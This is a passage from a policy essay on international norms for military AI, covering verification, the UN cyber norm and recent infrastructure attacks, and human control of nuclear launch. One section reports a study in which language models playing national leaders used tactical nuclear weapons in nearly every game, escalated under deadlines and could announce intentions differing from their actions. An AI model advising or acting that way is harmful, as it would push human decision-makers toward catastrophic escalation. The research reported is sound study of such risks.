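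This should make people cautious about an otherwise attractive rule that treats an army as guilty if it fails to produce its sealed records. The rule would stop a guilty army from escaping blame by saying that its recorder was destroyed, but an army that withholds its records to protect some other secret may be punished for a breach it never committed.

The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, distinguish two features of dual-use goods. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might discover.

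Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspections because the ships were easy to recognise and spies could see what was being built in the shipyards. Nuclear plants are harder to judge from outside, since the same equipment can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But they are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's armed forces and industry, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much else. Drones are hard to monitor either from outside or through inspections, because many military models look like civilian ones, and an inspector at a drone factory might learn about the weaknesses of other weapons or a company's trade secrets.

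Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found that agreements had failed for almost all of those that were both hard to recognise and widely used, including drones and cyber weapons. They expect AI to have the same problem. They suggest that agreements might avoid it by regulating what states do rather than what they possess, although other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

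Altmann's sealed records follow this approach, since they cover attacks and not factories. The delay also protects an army's current plans. But a year-old recording may still show an enemy how well the weapon's cameras work at night, so sealed records only reduce the conflict between proof and secrecy.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes building data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology will be enough. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if a rival uses AI to combine those reports with satellite pictures and hiring records. A state might also worry about what future software could extract from data it hands over today.

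Daley also points out that instruments cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments rather than scientific findings. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

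### Norms without inspectors

Some rules of war seem to work without inspection. Gubrud and Altmann note that the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers contain no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. One explanation is that people have internalized these rules, so an officer who finds a weapon disgusting won't use it even when nobody is looking.

Shame makes a breach worth less to the person who commits it, which the game can represent as a smaller g. If shame reduces the gain from 2b to half of b, the detection rate needed drops from 37 to about 13 percent, even with false accusations at 5 percent. Someone who would never consider a breach needs no monitoring.

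But both of those bans, though they lack inspectors, cover weapons that injure people in recognisable ways. A surgeon can see what an expanding bullet has done, and a group of soldiers with burned retinas would be hard to explain away. A soldier killed by an autonomous drone, however, has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. People also find it harder to internalise a rule if they never see anyone condemned for breaking it.

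People who know about a secret breach may also reveal it. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and the programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family dispute. Any large secret programme depends on many people staying silent. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If fifty people know, the chance that at least one of them talks that year is about 39 percent, slightly more than the 37 percent needed in the example. With five people, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

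Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about whistleblowers, whose value depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Secret work on an advanced model might involve hundreds of engineers. Changing a drone's settings so that it no longer waits for approval might take only a handful of soldiers, who may believe the change is keeping their friends alive. Leaks are least likely where the norm is weakest, because people rarely report something they don't think is wrong.

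An insider may also not know whether a breach occurred. A drone's operator can report that he lost contact before the attack, but he may not know whether the software struck the target he had marked. And the Iraqi defection came years after the concealment began. A similar delay would be too late if the breach had decided a war.

When someone uses AI to help make weapons of mass destruction, there may be no insider who could report it. A man can ask a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium without involving an accomplice. The company that runs the chatbot may notice, but if he uses a published model on his own computer, nobody else sees the conversation.

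## What norms against cyber attacks on vital services have achieved

Cyber attacks are also hard to see and easy to deny, and they rely on software that has many legitimate uses. A saboteur can break a substation through the same remote login that an engineer uses to update it. Governments have still spent more than ten years building a norm against such attacks on vital services. That norm is the closest precedent for one on AI, and its record is now long enough to judge.

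### What states agreed to

In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for how states should use information technology. Their report, UN (2015), is usually cited as A/70/174. Some of the norms are about helping other states, for example by sharing information about threats, and others are about restraint. The most important norm of restraint covers critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity and water that a society cannot do without. Under this norm, as quoted in UNIDIR's *GGE Recommendations International Law* (2019), a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of such services.

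The norm applies only when a state's activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it asks states not to do something that the law already forbids. The version that an American official had presented to a Senate subcommittee that May, quoted by the law and policy website Just Security, had no such condition. The UN experts called the norms voluntary and non-binding. CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report*, a commentary from an American think tank, objected that each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical.

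It is unclear which cyber attacks on vital services the norm forbids. Suppose hackers shut down a heating plant for an hour in peacetime. Governments disagree about whether such a brief interruption breaks international law, so they can also disagree about whether it breaks the norm.

The norm won universal agreement. In resolution 70/237 of December 2015, the General Assembly agreed by consensus that states should be guided by the experts' report, according to a later draft, UN (2021). The next expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, and two rival negotiations followed, one sponsored by Russia and one by the United States. Both ended in consensus in 2021. The UN working group open to all states restated the norm on critical infrastructure, and the smaller expert group built on the 2015 norms in its report, UN (2021).

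A second working group adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes its main result as the first permanent UN body on the subject. The General Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The new body, called the Global Mechanism, has had a slow start. Its organisational session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the working groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. At the first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports. The working groups were due to meet from 7 to 11 December. Global Partners Digital (2026), a campaigning organisation, warned that the body could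 stall if members take consensus to mean unanimity.

Formally, the norm passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states in a single vote. But the vote required very little of governments, since none had to dismantle anything or admit inspectors.

### Ukraine and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. TechRadar's *Researchers say Russian government hackers were behind attempted Poland power outage* identifies the hackers as Sandworm, a group the American government has linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In December 2016 hackers cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time with malicious software designed to operate grid equipment by itself.

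Ukraine blamed Russia for the 2015 attack within days, but Western governments said little. The European Union did not impose sanctions over the two attacks until July 2020, and American prosecutors charged six GRU officers that October.

In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and erased the data on the computers it reached. It soon spread beyond Ukraine and disabled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and American sanctions followed in March. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" but did not mention the UN norms.

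### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigated, compares the attacks to arson. At most of the farms, the hackers used default passwords to log in to control devices and installed corrupted software that made the devices restart endlessly. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program that would have erased the plant's data.

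CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that hackers had also reached a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. They stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the operators restored both before customers lost heat.

Polish ministers blamed Russia within about two weeks, but their accounts of the effects were less reliable. One minister said that the country had come very close to a blackout, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026). Yet CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) understated the effects, reporting no "negative consequences" even though a turbine had stopped.

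Investigators also disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. CERT Polska matched the servers and routers used in the attack to a group that the FBI associates with Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The security company ESET concluded, with medium confidence, that the malicious software came from Sandworm, a group within the GRU. CERT Polska thought the resemblance to Sandworm's software was too weak to settle the matter. Another destructive script didn't help identify the attackers, because a large language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features. If saboteurs routinely use AI to write their code, investigators will lose one of their usual clues.

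Formal accusations came on 13 July 2026, six and a half months after the attack. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* blames Centre 16 for sabotage in Poland and calls on Russia to follow the UN norms. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* calls the attack "reckless" and says it could have left 500,000 people without electricity, a figure that is close to the number of customers who get heat from the large plant. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) goes furthest, describing Russia's actions as violations of both international law and "established norms of responsible state behaviour".

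The penalties were modest. The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, and France moved to summon Russia's envoy (Ormiston, 2026, *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'*). The British list includes GRU officers, alleged cybercriminals and staff of a pro-Russian media company, but identifies nobody as an employee of Centre 16. Britain had already sanctioned more than 3,400 targets over the war in Ukraine, so 24 more probably changed little in Moscow.

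### Caracas, January 2026

Five days after the attack on Poland, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on Caracas. President Trump told reporters that "a certain expertise" had largely turned off the city's lights. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said Cyber Command had helped clear the way for the raid.

Barnes and Kurmanaev (2026), in *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities*, quote unnamed officials who said a cyber attack had cut power in the capital. Defense One (2026) also reports that cyber operations caused a temporary blackout. However, CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at at least three substations. Specialists who examined pictures of the damage thought it alone could explain the power cuts. A Venezuelan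 engineer told CyberScoop that few areas had lost power. The Pentagon had not confirmed that a cyber attack caused the power cuts, and nobody outside the American government can yet say how much, if anything, the hackers contributed.

The political reaction to the Maduro raid is easier to establish. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) notes that the public seldom hears about American cyber operations that may have disrupted civilian infrastructure. The president, however, advertised this one on the day of the raid. U.S. Cyber Command later said it was proud of its part in the mission but did not mention the grid. According to his office's *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing on U.S. Cyber Command*, Senator Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, called this and two other operations "a watershed moment for American military power". Venezuela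 blamed missiles for the damage to its substations, so other governments had little reason to invoke the cyber norm.

It is also unclear whether a cyber attack on the grid would have broken the norm. The phrase about international law may excuse the attack if the power supply was a lawful military target, but that excuse is much weaker if the raid itself was unlawful.

### Access without damage

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a group of Chinese state hackers who entered the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies. Microsoft and several governments exposed the group in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had had access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies thought it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because many of the networks held little that a spy would want. China denied responsibility.

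The hackers apparently damaged nothing, so they did not clearly break the norm, which covers activity that "damages" or "impairs" infrastructure. An intruder who only copies passwords and maps the machinery has done neither. Spying alone does not clearly break international law either.

Saboteurs still need this access. The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos thinks two Russian groups divide the work. One gains access and keeps it for long periods, and the other causes damage when the timing suits. At the large Polish heating plant, CERT Polska found signs of intruders from March 2025, although it could not prove that they also carried out the December attack. Until someone launched the destructive program, a lawyer could have argued that nobody had broken the norm.

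Nuclear restraint has a similar gap, since the taboo covers using the weapons but not owning them. But a missile stays in its owner's territory, while a hacker's preparations are inside the victim's systems. The victim may discover them in a crisis and be unable to tell whether they are for spying or for an imminent attack.

Governments could close the gap by declaring some systems, such as water pumps, off limits to any intrusion. But the states best able to make this rule work use such intrusions themselves and would have to give them up. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, told CyberScoop that the Caracas operation had probably taken months of work to find cyber targets, and that Americans had worked on similar systems in other countries.

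Chinese access has remained a problem. In August 2026, American authorities disrupted a years-long, China-backed hacking campaign whose targets included the Department of Energy and power companies, according to Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*.

### Did the norm fail?

The simplest reading of this record is that the norm failed, and the events of summer 2026 support that reading. On 26 July, two days after the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism ended, a coordinated attack began on more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that the town of Braham lost a pump for a couple of hours and that a county near Atlanta told residents to boil their water. By the end of the month, the FBI had counted victims in at least seven states.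 TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* reports the American cyber security agency's higher figure, which counts attempted attacks.

Officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) adds that investigators were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity. National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) mentions speculation that the attack was revenge for attacks on an Iranian water plant. Iran was also suspected of an attack that took a small British generator offline for four days that July, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). In November, it was suspected again, this time of attacks on up to 50 ships.

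American officials also suspected Russia in the ship attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *US said investigating Iran as prime suspect in fresh cyberattacks on ships* (2026).

| Attack | Effects | Time until governments assigned blame | Condemnation | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 and 2016 | 230,000 people without power for hours; part of Kyiv for an hour | Days for Ukraine (2015); years for most Western governments | Little at first outside Ukraine | EU sanctions and American charges in 2020 |
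| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion in damage worldwide | Almost 8 months | The US, Britain and allies: "reckless" | Sanctions and, later, criminal charges |
| Volt Typhoon, exposed 2023 | Long-term access; no known damage | At least 5 years after some intrusions | The US and close allies: preparation for sabotage | Exposure and loss of some access |
| Poland, 2025 | Ruined control devices; one turbine stopped briefly | 2 weeks for Poland; 6½ months for the EU and Britain | The EU, Britain and Poland, partly in terms of the UN norms | Sanctions, few of them clearly aimed at those responsible |
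| Caracas, 2026 | Local power cuts; cyber role unproven | Same day, by the American president | Little basis for an accusation under the cyber norm | No known penalty for the cyber role |
| American water utilities, 2026 | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | No formal attribution by late August | Warnings about unnamed attackers | None known by then |

On a more generous reading, the norm holds against destructive attacks in peacetime. Russia was already fighting in Ukraine in 2015, the attacks on American water came during a war with Iran, and the Caracas power cuts were part of a military raid. China, which was at peace with the United States, gained access but apparently did not tamper with the machinery. The attack on Poland is the clearest exception, because Poland was not at war with Russia and the attackers set out to destroy equipment. Counting that attack as part of the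 war in Ukraine, because Poland supports Ukraine, would mean that the norm protects only countries that take no side in any war.

The norm may have little to do with the restraint. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against each other, so cyber attacks usually achieve less than people expect. A grid operator can often restore power within hours of a cyber attack, whereas a missile destroys the transformer. An electricity specialist speaking to CyberScoop questioned why anyone planning to shoot at substations would also need a cyber attack.

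Fear of retaliation also fits the evidence. In the Atlantic Council's *Dispatches from the front lines of Russia-linked cyberattacks on Europe*, one contributor argues that Russia designed the Polish attack to stay below the level that would trigger NATO's promise of collective defence. An army that has spent five years inside a rival's networks also has good reason to wait for a war before attacking, because an attack would reveal its access.

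Fear and the limited usefulness of these attacks explain most of this record without the norm. The pattern fits the division between war and peace fairly well, but both motives would produce the same pattern. We would have evidence that the norm itself matters only if states held back for moral reasons when they were tempted to attack.

In 2011 American officials considered a cyber attack on Libya's air defences, and some objected that it would set a precedent for Russia or China, the New York Times reported that October. In Paul's terms, the objectors were protecting a tradition of non-use, which is weaker than a taboo. Barnes and Kurmanaev's sources say American forces used cyber weapons against Venezuela's air-defence radar in 2026. If those sources are right, even that tradition has weakened, at least for military targets.

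### Accusations as a way of building a norm

Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis, in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), see more value in public accusations than this record might suggest. They divide an accusation into attribution (deciding who did it), exposure (making the act public) and condemnation (declaring it wrong). Accusations can punish or deter, but a government can also help create a norm by accusing someone of breaking it. The accuser proposes a standard, and other governments show whether they accept it by joining in, staying silent or objecting.

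On this view, the July 2026 statements about Poland achieved something even if the sanctions did not hurt their targets. The White House condemned NotPetya in 2018 without mentioning the UN norms, but the EU and Poland now appealed to them directly. Sweden also made its first public accusation of this kind in April 2026, when it blamed a group with links to Russian intelligence for an attack on a heating plant. If governments keep making such accusations, the vague phrase "critical infrastructure" may become clearer through examples, much as court decisions clarify a law.

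But the condemnation of the attack on Poland came from Poland and its allies, with little sign of any from countries that had no stake in the dispute. American officials also spoke proudly of disrupting Caracas, which makes it harder for the United States to treat the next attack on a power grid as disgraceful.

Premature accusations could do damage too. The 2015 UN report warned that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government, and said that states should substantiate their accusations. That warning protects innocent states, but guilty ones can also use it to demand proof from accusers whose intelligence services will not publish it.

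### What carries over to AI

Governments can probably agree on a voluntary rule about AI fairly quickly, but the agreement will be little help in predicting how they will behave. Every UN member agreed to the norm against cyber attacks on vital services before most of its terms had a settled meaning.

The gap between gaining access and doing damage also has a parallel in AI. Under a rule against letting machines choose people to kill, an army could still install and test the necessary software on all its drones, then switch it on when it started losing, by which point it would be too late to negotiate.

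The Polish investigators could work from damaged devices and logs on the victims' own premises, and attribution still took months. The victims of an autonomous drone or of a chatbot's advice would usually have much less evidence.

The cyber norm also protects certain targets and doesn't prohibit hacking in general. Nobody has tried to make hacking as shameful as using poison gas, and a missile that destroys a power station does at least as much harm as malicious software. Two of the candidate AI taboos, on machine control of nuclear launch and on machines choosing people to kill, would apply to the method itself. The cyber norm's weak record is therefore poor evidence that people can't come to find those methods disgraceful.

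The frequency of breaches also matters. Hackers attack utilities so often, and usually with such limited effects, that governments can let many breaches pass. Killing by autonomous drones could become just as routine in a long war, giving people many chances to get used to it. A nuclear launch by a machine would be neither routine nor limited in its effects. Minor breaches would therefore not erode a norm against it, but governments would also have no such breaches on which to practise accusing each other.

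## AI control of nuclear launch

As far as outsiders know, no state lets software launch nuclear weapons. Most nuclear-armed states have also publicly promised to keep people in control of these weapons. States with well-protected arsenals give up little by promising this, because AI control would mainly save them minutes. The promises also differ in ways that could matter in a crisis.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

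The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet reviewed in July 2026, collects statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

| Who and when | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Political control, "regardless of any use of AI" |
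| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Information, decision and launch |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Pakistan, in reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
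| China, white paper of November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Responsibility, and control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information, decision and launch, "in all cases" |
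| Russia, national report of 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |

The American, British and French promise of 2022 is among the broadest. It covers the officers who warn a president of incoming missiles as well as the president, because it mentions "informing" a decision. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision. The Chinese wording, which refers to responsibility, is looser, since a person can be responsible for something he did not choose, as a captain is for his ship while he is asleep.

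Some governments also disagree about terminology. Russia told the UN in December 2024 that it opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Pakistan used that phrase, so the two could not easily agree on a text even if their militaries followed identical procedures.

The Biden-Xi statement does not appear to have led to anything more precise. A Chinese government summary echoed the American wording, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, but it was unclear whether talks would follow. By July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no agreed definitions and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle. The United States and Russia had written their 2026 reports for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation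 Treaty, which ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### The vote of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had proposed. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It urged nuclear-armed states to adopt and publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked those states to tell other governments, voluntarily, how they were carrying out the policies.

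The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, and four of those six had themselves promised human control.

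One likely reason is that the resolution goes further than most of the promises. It covers whole systems, including communications, and invites states to describe arrangements they normally keep secret. The United States also disliked the UN's involvement. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US complaint that a companion resolution, on military AI in general, risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. That complaint wasn't about nuclear command, but it is consistent with accepting human control while rejecting outside supervision.

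Less hostile governments had more specific reservations, which they explained at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between the risks and the opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour, but complained that the text ignored what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons and could have said more about how AI might make nuclear war less likely. It also thought one paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt, by contrast, regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-armed states, which still did not support it.

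The resolution's 118 votes put it well past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, but most of the states critical to this norm voted against it. The resolution also placed the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. On 19 October 2026, India told the committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

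### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

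These words cover far more than nuclear weapons, which Bessent didn't mention, but they require less than the 2022 promise. The person "involved" could be an officer who switches a system on and doesn't supervise it afterward. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The public has only one side's account, from an official who does not command any forces.

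### From the first alert to the launch

"Human in the loop" sounds like a description of the whole process, but a launch involves several steps, and software could do a different amount of the work at each one. If a country thought it was under attack, they would run roughly as follows:

1. **Sensing.** Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars later pick up the missiles.
2. **Warning.** Computers match the signals to an attack and alert the officers on duty.
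3. **Assessment.** The officers judge whether the alert is real, who is attacking and what the missiles will hit.
4. **Options.** Staff set out possible responses, from waiting to an attack on the enemy's missile silos or cities.
5. **Authorization.** The leader chooses a response and proves her identity with a code.
6. **Execution.** Crews check that the order is genuine and fire.

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes less. The first three steps take up much of that time, so the leader may have only a few minutes.

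Human control over "the decision" covers the fifth step, and "executing" adds the sixth. "Informing" extends it to the third and fourth steps, and possibly the first two, but the 2022 wording limits this to "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions those are. No government could keep computers out of sensing and warning altogether, because people can't watch the whole sky.

Suppose that software does most of steps two to four. Aides wake the president, who has six minutes to decide. A screen shows a 91 percent chance that the attack is real and lists three responses, with an estimate of the deaths under each. Her adviser is looking at the same screen and has nothing to add. She approves the response at the top of the list. People passed on the information, made the decision and will turn the keys, so on a lenient reading her government has kept even the 2022 promise.

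Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders in a hurry may receive a list of options, written by an algorithm, that leaves out the more creative ways to avoid a war. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment.

The 91 percent on the screen could also be badly wrong without anyone in the room being able to tell. Take some invented numbers. On a given day of a crisis, the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 10,000. The satellites would detect 99 percent of real attacks, but on one peaceful day in 1,000 they report an attack that isn't happening. When an alert comes, the chance that it is real is

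(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 percent

because false alarms are about ten times as common as attacks. If a separate radar, which would confirm 99 percent of real attacks and only 1 percent of false alarms, then reports missiles too, the chance rises to about 91 percent. But if the second report comes from an AI model that has analysed the same satellite data, it may only repeat the first mistake, and the true figure could still be 9 percent. A president who takes the model for an independent witness will be almost certain of an attack that probably isn't happening.

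In September 1983, a new satellite system alerted a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, to five American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. With Petrov still in the loop, an AI adviser might have supported his doubts by finding that the pattern resembled reflected light, or it might have given him a fluent explanation of why an enemy would start with five missiles.

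### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet system called Perimeter kept people in the loop but gave them very little to decide. Soviet leaders feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. As the journalist David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009), the designers considered a fully automatic system, but the Soviet Union built one that still needed officers. It tested the system in 1984 and put it into service the next year. It was meant to work like this:

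1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which gives permission in advance.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it has lost contact with the leadership.
4. If there have been explosions and the leadership is silent, a few duty officers in a deep bunker have the authority to act.
5. They launch command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

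The officers would probably know only what the system reported about the war, and they would already have instructions on what to do. Keeping humans involved would matter mostly for the possibility that one of them would refuse, because his country would be in ruins and killing millions of foreigners would not bring it back.

Perimeter is therefore a hard case for every promise of human control. It resembles the ship's missile defence that a captain switches on in advance, except that here someone has to act again at the end. A Russian government could say that human judgment plays "a decisive role", because leaders activated the system and officers pressed the button. The UN resolution would forbid it only on a strict reading of "informing", since sensors, not people, establish that an attack has taken place. If an AI model replaced those sensors and also judged who had attacked, the officers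 would have even less to decide, and Russia would not need to reword its promise.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on such a system, offered a serious argument for it. He thought it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who expects retaliation to follow even if he dies can wait to find out whether an alert is real. If Yarynich is right, automating some of the last steps protects human judgment earlier in the process. But the benefit depends on the sensors and communication checks working properly in a real nuclear crisis, which no one can rehearse.

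### Language models in simulated crises

Governments do not publish how AI systems would advise them in a nuclear crisis, but researchers can test commercial models in games that simulate one. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

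On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo did not hold the models back.

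These results are weak evidence of how often a real system would recommend a nuclear attack. The models had no population to lose and knew only what the game told them, and players offered many degrees of nuclear use may be more inclined to try them. Twenty-one games between three models is a small sample, and the models might have behaved differently under other instructions. A military warning system may not contain a language model, and a government that used one as an adviser would presumably train and test it for that job. The models in Payne's games also made the decisions themselves, whereas an adviser has to persuade somebody.

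The effect of the deadline is still worth taking seriously, because real launch decisions have deadlines. A staff that tested its AI adviser only in exercises without time pressure could be misled about what the adviser would recommend with six minutes left.

### What a stronger rule could require

Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to formally commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the easiest step, because most of them have already said something similar. But a treaty that only repeated those statements would share their weakness, which is that a president who approves whatever an AI system recommends still formally controls the decision.

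He therefore suggests further measures, including automated "firebreaks" to stop AI systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. The audits would be the hardest to obtain, because an inspector who learned how an order reaches the missiles might also learn how to stop it.

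A ban on AI advice would address the weakness by keeping AI out of assessment and options. "No AI advice" has some of the simplicity of "no gas", but it would be hard to say where AI begins, since warning systems have used computers for decades. The ban would also rule out the help Switzerland had in mind, such as a model that recognises a false alarm. An anxious staff officer could break it by asking a general-purpose model a question on another computer.

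A narrower ban might work better. It would let software report what the sensors had detected but not propose or rank nuclear responses. The difference between reporting and recommending is closer to one of kind than of degree, and people would still devise the options. The ban would not prevent the mistaken 91 percent, because that figure is a report, even though it may leave a president with only one option.

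*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), by Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, instead proposes a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, similar to the limits regulators set on the probability of an accident at a nuclear power plant. A state could then use AI wherever it liked, as long as the whole system stayed under the limit. This addresses the danger directly, whereas keeping a human in the loop is useful only if he makes a disaster less likely, which a tired officer with automation bias may not do.

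It is hard to know whether a state has kept to a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year for each of the nine nuclear-armed states, the chance of at least one accidental launch over fifty years would still be more than 4 percent. Even eighty years without an accident could not confirm that the risk is that low. If the world's true risk were 3.7 percent a year, about forty times what the limit allows, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of getting through those eighty years without one. Engineers would have to estimate the risk from the parts of the system instead, and they have no settled way to do that for AI.

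A numerical limit on risk is also a poor basis for stigma. People can be disgusted by the idea of a machine starting a nuclear war, but hardly anyone will be disgusted by a risk of 1 in 9,000. Engineers could use the limit when they build the system, while everyone else could condemn violations of a simpler rule about machines and launch decisions.

All three proposals would be easier to follow if leaders had more time. Kimball also recommends moving away from plans for a prompt nuclear counterattack.

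### Does the restraint pass the three tests?
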